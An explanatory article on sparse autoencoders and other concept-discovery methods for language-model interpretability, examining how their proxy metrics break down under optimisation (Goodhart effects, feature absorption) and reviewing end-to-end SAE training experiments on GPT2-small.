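# What happens when concept discovery methods are tuned to the scores used to judge them

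## Dictionaries of concepts and the scores that judge them

A concept discovery method breaks the internal activity of a neural network into parts that should each correspond to a concept, such as "text in French" or "the name of a city". The result is called a dictionary, and it is a set of directions, one for each supposed concept. The most common method today is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one. They instead compute proxy metrics, such as how closely the dictionary reproduces the original activity, and then train and choose dictionaries to do well on them. A metric may stop tracking a dictionary's quality once researchers optimise for it.

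### Why the concepts have to be discovered

For each token of text (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that many of these numbers, or neurons, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept.

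One proposed explanation is superposition. Activation vectors in the small model Pythia-70M have 512 coordinates, so at most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular. The model can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap a little, and the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. On this view, an activation $x$ is a sum $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, where the $g_j$ are the directions of the model's concepts and the $a_j$ are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. The directions and strengths are unknown, and a dictionary is an attempt to recover the directions from many examples of $x$.

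This is a hypothesis about how networks store information, and it may be only partly true. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) concludes that linear representation and superposition each hold in some settings and fail in others.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers $h$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

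$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the latent adds when it fires. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly, but small changes to the weights leave that count unchanged, so gradient descent can't reduce it.

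An invented example with three coordinates and four latents shows the arithmetic. Let $x = (2.1, 1.6, 2.05)$, and let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $d_3 = (0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and $d_4 = (-0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Suppose latent 1 fires on French and latent 2 on legal language. The encoder uses the same four directions with a bias of −0.1 each, and the decoder has no bias. Taking the dot product of $x$ with each direction and subtracting 0.1 gives 2.0, 2.5, −0.05 and −0.08. ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves $h = (2.0, 2.5, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns

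$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,d_1 + 2.5\,d_2 = (2.0, 1.5, 2.0)$$

Three opaque numbers have become "French, strength 2; legal language, strength 2.5", at the cost of a squared error of 0.0225.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ the total loss is $0.0225 + 0.2 \times 4.5 = 0.9225$. The same two latents could fit the activation better: strengths of 2.1 and 2.6 would cut the squared error to 0.0025. But they would raise the penalty to 0.94 and the total to 0.9425, so training settles on the worse fit. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and several newer designs exist partly to avoid it. The variants that matter for the later evidence differ mainly in how they decide which latents may fire:

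- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents for each input, set the rest to zero and drop the penalty term. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, scaled this design to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.
- BatchTopK SAEs spread the same budget over a batch of inputs during training, so that one input may use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, which stays at zero below the threshold and keeps its full strength above it.
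- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, and each must reconstruct the input from its own latents alone. The hope is that general concepts settle in the small inner dictionaries and specialised ones in the outer.
- Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each for its fit to whatever the earlier ones have left unexplained.

### What each score measures, and what it stands in for

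The oldest scores come from the training objective. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Because its size depends on the scale of the activations, researchers usually divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation. One minus that ratio is the explained variance. Researchers use both as proxies for faithfulness, which is how well the dictionary captures what is in the activation. But both weight errors in every direction equally, so even a small error may fall in a direction that the model's behaviour depends on.

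L0 is the average number of latents active per input (two, in the example above). It is used as a proxy for interpretability because a person can read a list of twenty active concepts but can do little with a list of two thousand. The penalty $\|h\|_1$ in the standard SAE's loss is a proxy for L0, and so only an indirect proxy for interpretability. Reconstruction generally improves as more latents fire, so comparisons of SAEs normally plot fidelity against L0 instead of reporting either alone.

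Output loss asks whether the reconstruction is good enough for the model itself. Researchers run the language model on some text, put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$ at one layer, and let the run continue. They then measure how far the predictions moved, either as KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) or as the rise in cross-entropy, the model's ordinary next-token loss. It is a proxy for having kept the parts of the activation that the model uses. Many papers report a rescaled version, loss recovered:

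$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal cross-entropy, $H^*$ is the value with the SAE in place, and $H_0$ is the value with the activation set to zero.

The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Zeroing the main activation stream breaks a language model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% against this baseline, but inserting the same SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

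The autointerp score, unlike these numbers, involves the meaning of a latent. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire on other passages. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. Among the first five latents of one of their dictionaries, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

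Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use a simpler form in *SAEBench*, which has become the standard suite of SAE evaluations. The judge is given fourteen passages for each latent, ten random and four chosen because the latent fires there, and the score is the share it sorts correctly. A judge that rejected all fourteen would score about 71% if the latent is silent on the random ones, so scores should be compared with that baseline. Autointerp is a proxy for how well a person can understand the latent. A description can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score for that unit under an earlier version of the method.

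Sparse probing works in the opposite direction, from a known concept to the latents. Researchers take texts labeled by, for instance, language or the author's profession, and find the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. They then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent predicts the human label well. The score is a proxy for whether the dictionary contains the concepts people would look for, and it rests on a strong assumption about which concepts are natural for the model. SAEBench's original version of the test has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The later sae-probes variant, which Chanin (2026) describes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, extends this to 113 datasets.

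The remaining general scores measure disentanglement, or whether separate concepts have separate latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier deliberately trained on only male professors and female nurses, so it picks up gender along with profession. The evaluator finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations. SCR is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, if the biased classifier gets 60% right, a classifier trained directly on profession gets 90%, and zeroing those latents raises the biased classifier to 75%, the score is 0.5.

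Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. One classifier detects dentists, another attorneys, and so on. Removing the "dentist" latents should damage the dentist classifier but not affect the attorney classifier. The score is the damage to the intended classifier minus the average damage to the others. Both scores depend on how many latents the evaluator removes (SAEBench tries from 5 to 500). After an audit, Chanin advises against using either score.

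RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests edits that change the model's answers instead of a classifier's. Given sentences about Paris, the evaluator replaces selected latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo and lets the model continue. With a good dictionary, such an edit can change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change (cause) and how well it preserves everything else (isolation), and it serves as a proxy for precise causal control over single facts.

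SAEBench also has two narrower tests. The unlearning score measures how far researchers can suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology through its latents without hurting its answers on other subjects. The absorption score detects cases where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the tokens that begin with S but miss an arbitrary 5%, where latents for particular words carry that information instead.

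### Three ways a proxy becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The usual modern wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For dictionaries, a Goodhart effect is any weakening or reversal of the link between a score and quality that comes from optimising or selecting on the score. The link is often real at first. Reconstructing activations with few latents gave researchers interpretable latents, and Cunningham and colleagues cite experimental and theoretical results in which this kind of objective recovers the directions that generated the data. How far the link survives pressure from optimisation and selection is an open question, and that pressure can come from three places.

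The most direct is the training loss. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to lower it, in any way the formula allows. In the example above, an SAE could lower an early form of the loss by doubling the lengths of $d_1$ and $d_2$ and halving the strengths of the two latents. The reconstruction would not change and exactly two latents would still be active, but the penalty would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Researchers now usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one. The problem was easy to find because it is visible in the equation. Absorption also results from lowering the loss, since leaving the "starts with S" latent off means one fewer active latent, but no constraint on the lengths of the directions removes it.

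A score can also be used to choose among finished dictionaries. Researchers train SAEs with different penalties, widths, learning rates or numbers of steps, score each one, and keep the best. Karvonen and colleagues list tuning hyperparameters and selecting an SAE for a given task among the uses of their suite. No gradient flows from the score, so selection applies weaker pressure than training on the score does, but the pressure grows with the number of candidates. Selection also favors scores raised by noise, so the highest of two hundred scores reflects partly a better dictionary and partly a lucky measurement.

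Tuning to the scores happens most slowly across the field as a whole. According to Chanin, researchers justify each new architecture by small gains in the proxy metrics, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. The main papers fit this description. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU as the state of the art in reconstruction at a given sparsity on the model Gemma 2 9B. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports lower MSE and lower output loss than TopK at an L0 of 32 on two models.

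Against JumpReLU, however, the two scores in that second paper disagree. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the better reconstruction at every sparsity level tested and the better output loss only at the sparsest. Which architecture "won" on that model depends on the column one reads. (An exception to the pattern is *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduces the matching pursuit SAE as a tool for hierarchical concepts and explicitly disclaims any attempt at a superior architecture.)

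A researcher who trains a dictionary on MSE can check it for damage with sparse probing, which played no part in the training. Once she uses sparse probing to pick the checkpoint, it is no longer a held-out metric for that dictionary. Even if she never looked at the sparse probing score, she may have inherited an architecture that earlier researchers adopted because it scored well. This influence is hard to trace because her own experiment has no record of it.

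### Why a failure need not show

In most of machine learning, researchers notice a Goodhart effect fairly soon. For example, a classifier that exploits a quirk of its training data does badly on new examples with correct labels. There are no correct labels for the concepts inside a language model, so a dictionary can describe them less accurately even as all its scores improve.

Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, exactly one of which fires on each input. Its L0 is therefore the lowest possible. It can assign a separate latent to every possible activation and reproduce each one perfectly, so its MSE is zero. Its output loss is also zero, because the model receives its original activation unchanged. But this SAE is a lookup table with no structure, so it is worthless as an account of the model's concepts.

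Sparse probing would probably detect that table, since no single entry in it could stand for "French". But tests with human labels cover only the concepts that somebody has labeled, a tiny part of a dictionary with 65,000 latents. Reading the latents by hand can also miss failures. A person who inspects the passages on which the "starts with S" latent fires will see words that start with S, but not the 5% of such words that the latent misses.

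A low output loss also doesn't show that an SAE matches the language model's internal workings, because two networks can compute the same outputs by different algorithms. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and point out that if safety researchers search an SAE for circuits of deception and find none, the language model may still have them.

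## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimised

The lookup-table SAE is an extreme case. Many imperfect scores are still worth optimising up to a point that depends on the pattern of their errors.

### The proxy as goal plus discrepancy

Give every candidate dictionary a true quality $G$, which nobody can observe, and a score $M$, which anybody can compute:

$$M = G + \xi$$

The discrepancy $\xi$ includes every difference between the score and $G$, from lasting bias in the score to random measurement error. Scores where lower is better, such as reconstruction error, need their sign flipped. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimisation as selection. It keeps only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold and examines how $G$ changes as the threshold rises.

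The easiest case has $G$ and $\xi$ independent, each with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Expected quality then rises in a straight line with the score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and the real share of any gain in score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

When the variances are equal, half of the expected gain in $M$ is a gain in $G$. Suppose a researcher trains 100 dictionaries and keeps the one with the highest score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, so the highest draw is expected to lie about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. $M$ is the sum of two independent parts of equal variance, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of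 $G$. The winning score is therefore about $2.51 \times 1.414 = 3.55$ standard deviations of $G$ above average, and the winner's true quality is about half that, or 1.77, above average. Choosing on $G$ directly would have gained 2.51.

The true gain grows more slowly as more dictionaries are compared. The same calculation gives a gain of 1.09 for the best of 10 and 1.59 for the best of 50, and going from 50 to 100 dictionaries adds only 0.18.

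The score also predicts quality less well near the top. In this example, its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all candidates and about 0.30 within the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation eventually goes to zero, though very slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign form of the law, because quality keeps rising even as the score stops predicting quality among the best candidates.

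How benign it is depends on the pool of dictionaries. If the hundred dictionaries differ only in their random seeds, their true quality $G$ may hardly vary, while the discrepancy $\xi$ varies as much as before. If the variance of $\xi$ is nine times that of $G$, only a tenth of the winner's lead in score reflects higher true quality.

### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on normal distributions making extreme values very rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains what changes when distributions have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Under normal distributions, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high $G$ and a fairly high discrepancy $\xi$ together, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. Under heavy tails, it most likely comes from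 a single extreme value. If $\xi$ has the heavier tail, that extreme value is nearly always an error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for independent quality $G$ and error $\xi$. As the selection threshold rises, expected quality returns to the average of the unselected pool if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

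Quality has to fall as it returns to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law. Mild selection raises expected quality, but stricter selection lowers it sharply. In part of the score range, higher-scoring candidates are worse than lower-scoring ones.

Some arithmetic shows how that can happen. If the density of the error falls as its size to the power −3.5, an error known to exceed some large value $x$ exceeds it by $x/1.5$ on average. With a threshold of 3, a worthless candidate ($G = 0$) needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and those that pass average a score of 5. A perfect candidate ($G = 1$) needs an error of only 2, and those that pass average 4.33. Good candidates pass more often, but the bad ones that pass score higher on average.

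Even when a score correlates strongly with the goal, the safe amount of selection can be small. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection is safe down to about the top 49% of candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and down to the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Most dictionary scores don't literally have heavy-tailed errors, because they are bounded. Probing accuracy can't exceed 100%, for example, and explained variance can't exceed one. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, but more search can still give a worse result. Suppose one dictionary in a thousand is degenerate, with a perfect score and no value. A search over 10 candidates includes a degenerate dictionary about 1% of the time, while a search over 10,000 almost always includes one and selects it for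 its perfect score.

That example also breaks the assumption of independence, because the flaw that ruins the dictionary is what raises its score. Under independence, selection never leaves expected quality below the average of the pool, but without it, selection can do worse than a random pick. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the error tends to be largest when quality is lowest, and expected quality falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case where expected quality falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality.

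Dependence can't produce a rise followed by a fall if $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal. Expected quality is then still a straight line in the score, with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}$$

so a score that is a useful guide at the start stays one. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and nobody has measured the joint distribution of $G$ and $\xi$ for dictionaries, since that would require knowing $G$.

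### From choosing a dictionary to training one

All of this assumes that candidates are drawn from a fixed pool. That describes a researcher choosing among finished SAEs fairly well, but it describes training poorly, because gradient descent adjusts the dictionary to improve the score and can reach dictionaries so unusual that no pool of realistic size would contain one.

Picking the best of $n$ candidates can shift the distribution only a limited amount, while training has no such cap. The KL divergence of the winners' distribution from the original pool is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for $n = 100$ and only 5.9 for $n = 1000$.

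*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two effects. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score selects for noise as well as quality, as in the normal example. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes candidates outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. A correlation measured on ordinary SAEs is therefore weak evidence about an SAE that training has pushed outside their range.

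Experiments outside interpretability have found the downturn that extremal Goodhart would produce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model (a network that scores a language model's answers) in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. The large model's score first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise in the proxy would not cause a fall, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. The fall appeared under both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, so selection alone can cause it.

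In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small decision problems, each with a true reward and a set of proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised the proxies increasingly hard. True reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain this geometrically, by treating the achievable behaviours as a solid with flat faces, where the best behaviour for any reward lies at a corner. A proxy close enough to the true reward leads to the same corner, but one beyond a critical angle from the true reward leads to a different corner.

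SAE training has a more complicated landscape than these toy problems, so the 19.3% doesn't carry over, but the location of the optimum matters in both. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two problems. Training can fail to reach an objective's optimum, because of too little data, too small a network or an imperfect optimiser, or the optimum itself can be wrong. Better training fixes only the first problem, so it won't fix absorption, which is a clear case of the second.

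### Absorption: a lower loss for the wrong dictionary

Suppose a parent concept, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of tokens, and a child concept, such as the word "short", is present on 2% and never occurs without the parent. Let their directions $g_p$ and $g_c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let each concept have strength 1 whenever it is present. The activation is then $g_p$ on 8% of tokens, $g_p + g_c$ on 2%, and zero on the rest.

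The faithful dictionary has one latent per concept. The parent latent fires on 10% of tokens and adds $g_p$, and the child latent fires on 2% and adds $g_c$. Together they contribute $0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12$ to L0.

Another dictionary reconstructs every token equally well with fewer active latents. Its child latent adds $g_p + g_c$, which includes the parent's direction, so its parent latent can stay off whenever the child is present. The parent latent then fires on 8% of tokens and the child latent on 2%, for an L0 of 0.10. An ordinary encoder can implement this by computing the parent latent from the dot product of the activation with $g_p - g_c$, which is 1 when the parent is present alone and 0 when the child is also present.

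| | Faithful pair | Absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 10% of tokens | 8% of tokens |
| Child latent fires on | 2% of tokens | 2% of tokens |
| Child latent adds | $g_c$ | $g_p + g_c$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Penalty $\|h\|_1$, unit-length directions | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| Parent latent's recall | 100% | 80% |

Recall is the share of tokens with the concept on which the latent fires, and for the parent latent it is $8/10$. The absorbing pair has a lower sparsity penalty under both versions of the penalty. With directions fixed at length one, the child latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ to add $g_p + g_c$, but the total of $0.08 + 0.02\sqrt{2}$ is still less than the 0.12 without absorption. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit the number of latents per input, so leaving the parent inactive frees a slot for another latent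 that can reduce the error elsewhere.

Absorption gets worse with more children. Suppose five such children, each on a different 2% of tokens, together cover every token where the parent concept is present. The faithful dictionary then averages 0.20 active latents per token and the absorbing one 0.10, and the absorbing dictionary's parent latent never fires. A wider SAE has room for more of these specialised latents, which is a reason to suspect that adding width won't fix the problem.

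Most scores don't reveal the swap. The reconstruction is identical, so MSE and output loss stay the same, and L0 improves. A language model that describes the parent latent from the passages where that latent fires will miss the gap, as a human reader would. Sparse probing detects the difference, but it needs labels for the parent concept. On a balanced test set, the parent latent alone would score 90% instead of 100%.

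The example assumes that parent and child always occur in a constant ratio. A single latent can only add $g_p$ and $g_c$ in a fixed ratio, so if their relative strengths vary from token to token, full absorption adds some reconstruction error. Whether training still produces full absorption then depends on how heavily the loss weighs sparsity.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*. They found it in latents that seemed to reliably detect a token's first letter, a test case they chose because the correct label for every token is known. In a toy model, an SAE recovered the true features when they fired independently, but absorbed one of them when it fired only alongside another. They also checked hundreds of SAEs trained on language models and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't remove the problem. The derivation predicts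 this, because the absorbing pair has a lower loss under any positive sparsity penalty.

### Optima without meaning

Absorption gives a definite wrong answer. Other objectives leave the answer open, and an early example comes from image classifiers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed judging a set of concepts by its completeness, meaning how well the classifier's output can be predicted from the concepts alone. The evaluator computes a score for each concept on each image, trains a small network to map those scores back to an activation, and passes the result through the rest of the classifier. Completeness is then

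$$\eta = \frac{A_{\mathrm{concepts}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}{A_{\mathrm{full}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

where the $A$s are the accuracies using the concepts, guessing at random, and using the original activation. If those are 70%, 10% and 90%, completeness is 0.75. The form is close to that of loss recovered, the rescaled output loss for SAEs.

Yeh and colleagues used completeness as both a training target and a score, and acknowledged its limitations. Under certain conditions, the concepts that maximise it are the leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. This holds when the classifier already predicts its labels exactly, squared error replaces accuracy as the measure of success, and the rest of the network preserves distances between activations. Predicting the output as closely as possible then means reconstructing the activation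 as closely as possible from $m$ numbers, which the first $m$ principal components do best.

Real networks don't preserve distances, and Yeh and colleagues call the conditions stringent. The result is still a warning, because the directions of greatest variance need not correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

Even without those conditions, completeness doesn't identify a unique set of concepts. When concept scores are plain projections, completeness depends only on the space the directions span, and infinitely many sets of directions span the same space. Suppose two directions stand for "stripes" and "grass", with scores $s$ and $g$. Replacing the directions with their sum and difference changes the scores to $s + g$ and $s - g$. A predictor can still recover $s$ as half the sum of the new scores and $g$ as half their difference, so completeness is unchanged, but neither new direction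 has a clear meaning. Setting small scores to zero, as Yeh and colleagues do, means the two pairs are no longer exactly tied on completeness, but it doesn't guarantee that the readable pair scores higher. A similar lack of uniqueness may contribute to the instability of SAEs trained only on KL divergence.

Yeh and colleagues responded by adding two terms to the objective. One rewards a concept's direction for being close to the activations of its nearest image patches, so that those patches look alike to a person. The other penalises similarity between different concepts' directions. These terms rule out many of the meaningless solutions, but someone has to choose their weights, and similarity between patches is itself a proxy for meaning.

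### When SAE training can recover the true concepts

SAEs break this kind of tie with sparsity. Mixing "stripes" and "grass" would make two latents fire where one was enough, so the unmixed pair scores better on the objective. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this advantage is enough to find the right directions. The paper assumes the superposition hypothesis, with independent concepts of strengths $x$ mixed into a shorter activation vector $Wx$. It then solves for the optimal SAE in a simplified form, with no biases, no penalty term, and the same weights in encoder and decoder. In the geometries it considers, the optimal SAE has exactly the right directions but can still identify the wrong concepts in an activation.

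In one of their examples, three concepts share two coordinates. Concept 1 lies along the first coordinate, while concepts 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the second. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$, because 1.0 and 0.8 mostly cancel. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so concept 2, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than concept 1, and concept 3 appears to be absent.

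Decoding those strengths gives $(0.5, 0.2)$ again, so the reconstruction error is zero. The squared error in the concept strengths themselves is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$. Cui and colleagues derive a general formula for the gap between the two losses at this solution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{true}} = e^\top (W^\top W - I)\, e$$

Here $e$ is the error in the concept strengths, and $W^\top W - I$ contains the overlaps between the concepts' directions. In the example the gap is −1.28, which hides the true error completely. The gap is an explicit form of $\xi$ from the earlier model. It is a function of the error that the loss should measure, so the two are far from independent.

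Recovery succeeds when concepts are extremely sparse. As the probability that each concept is present goes to zero, almost every non-empty activation contains only one concept, so there is no other concept to cancel it. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are optimal in this limit, and that they are the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are concepts.

Language models probably don't meet this condition. If 32 out of 65,000 concepts are present on each token, each concept is present on only 0.05% of tokens on average, but every token still has far more than one concept. However, the example above represents directly opposed concepts in only two coordinates. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps and the resulting errors may be much smaller.

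Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activation coordinates that mix more concepts, and report that the resulting latents are more interpretable. But their theory assumes independent concepts, so it doesn't cover the parent and child concepts that cause absorption. Making these concepts rarer would not prevent absorption, because the child never appears without its parent. If both concepts in the absorption example were a thousand times rarer, the absorbing pair would still have an L0 one sixth lower, and the parent latent would still miss 20% of its tokens.

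## Experiments that train dictionaries on the model's output

Output loss looks like a better training target than reconstruction error, because it is unaffected by errors in parts of an activation that the language model never uses. But researchers also use output loss to judge SAEs, so training on it directly tests what happens when a proxy becomes the target. Braun, Taylor and colleagues ran an early controlled version of this test in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They trained SAEs of the same design on three losses and compared them on several scores, some of which were not used in training.

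They object to reconstruction error because a wide SAE can lower it slightly by splitting one latent into several narrower ones, each covering a smaller share of the data, even if the language model doesn't treat those cases differently. Those latents then can't represent directions that do affect the model's predictions.

### Three losses for the same SAE

All the SAEs had the standard ReLU design. In the main experiment, they read the activations entering layer 6 of GPT2-small, a language model whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

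Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at the SAE's layer $l$ and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ its reconstruction. When the model continues from the reconstruction, it produces slightly different activations $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ at each later layer $k$, and finally predictions $\hat{y}$ in place of the original $y$. The three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}} = \|x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)}\|_2^2 + \phi\|h\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\|h\|_1$$

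$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\|h\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|x^{(k)} - \hat{x}^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the last term. The first loss gives the ordinary, local SAE. The second gives an SAE trained only on KL divergence and sparsity, called the KL-only SAE below. The third adds the reconstruction error at every layer after the SAE and gives the downstream SAE. Neither of the last two losses includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

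Braun and colleagues made their design choices to suit the local SAE and reused them for the other two SAEs, so the comparison probably isn't biased in favor of output training. In separate tests, they also gave the local SAE more latents and twice as much training text. Neither change noticeably improved its trade-off between L0 and output loss.

### Fewer latents for the same output

One close comparison used three SAEs that raised GPT2-small's cross-entropy by similar amounts. The model's normal cross-entropy on the test text is 3.139.

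| Layer 6 of GPT2-small | Local | KL-only | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Length of reconstruction, relative to original | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Training time | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

The local SAE needed 2.5 times as many active latents per token (L0) as the KL-only SAE to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Braun and colleagues also compared the SAEs at equal L0, and found that both kinds trained on the model's output increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did, for L0 between 50 and 300. Results at layer 2 were similar. The advantage of output training was smaller at layer 10, near the end of the network, where a KL-only SAE with an L0 of 62.3 raised cross-entropy by 0.131 and a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9 raised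 it by 0.202.

A live latent is one that fires at least once in 500,000 tokens, and a dictionary with fewer live latents takes less work to study. The reduction in live latents is harder to attribute to the loss itself, because part of it may come from the training settings. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of live latents for all three kinds of SAE, and the output-trained SAEs at layer 6 had much larger gradients.

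These results are unsurprising because KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy are nearly the same measurement. A large gain shows that the optimiser worked and that reconstruction error had been a poor substitute for output loss. The other scores are needed to judge whether the dictionary became a better description of the model.

### The same output by a different path

The KL-only SAE was much worse than the local SAE at reconstructing activations at every later layer, although the final predictions were about equally good. With the KL-only SAE inserted, the model reached similar predictions through different internal states in the later layers.

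Part of the difference was that the KL-only SAE's reconstructions were shorter than the original activations, averaging 31% of the original length at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10. These averages exclude the first token of each passage, whose activation is unusually large. The KL loss barely penalizes this shrinkage because GPT-2 rescales an activation to a standard size before each layer processes it.

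Shrinkage still matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose the original activation is $(3, 4)$ and the SAE returns $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction and one fifth of the length. If we ignore the centring that GPT-2 also applies, the next layer receives the same rescaled vector in both cases and computes the same output, say $(1, 0)$. The model adds this output to the activation, so the original becomes $(4, 4)$ and the shrunken one becomes $(1.6, 0.8)$. These vectors point in different directions, so all further layers receive different inputs even after rescaling. The predictions can still be right if such distortions cancel or if later layers aren't sensitive to them.

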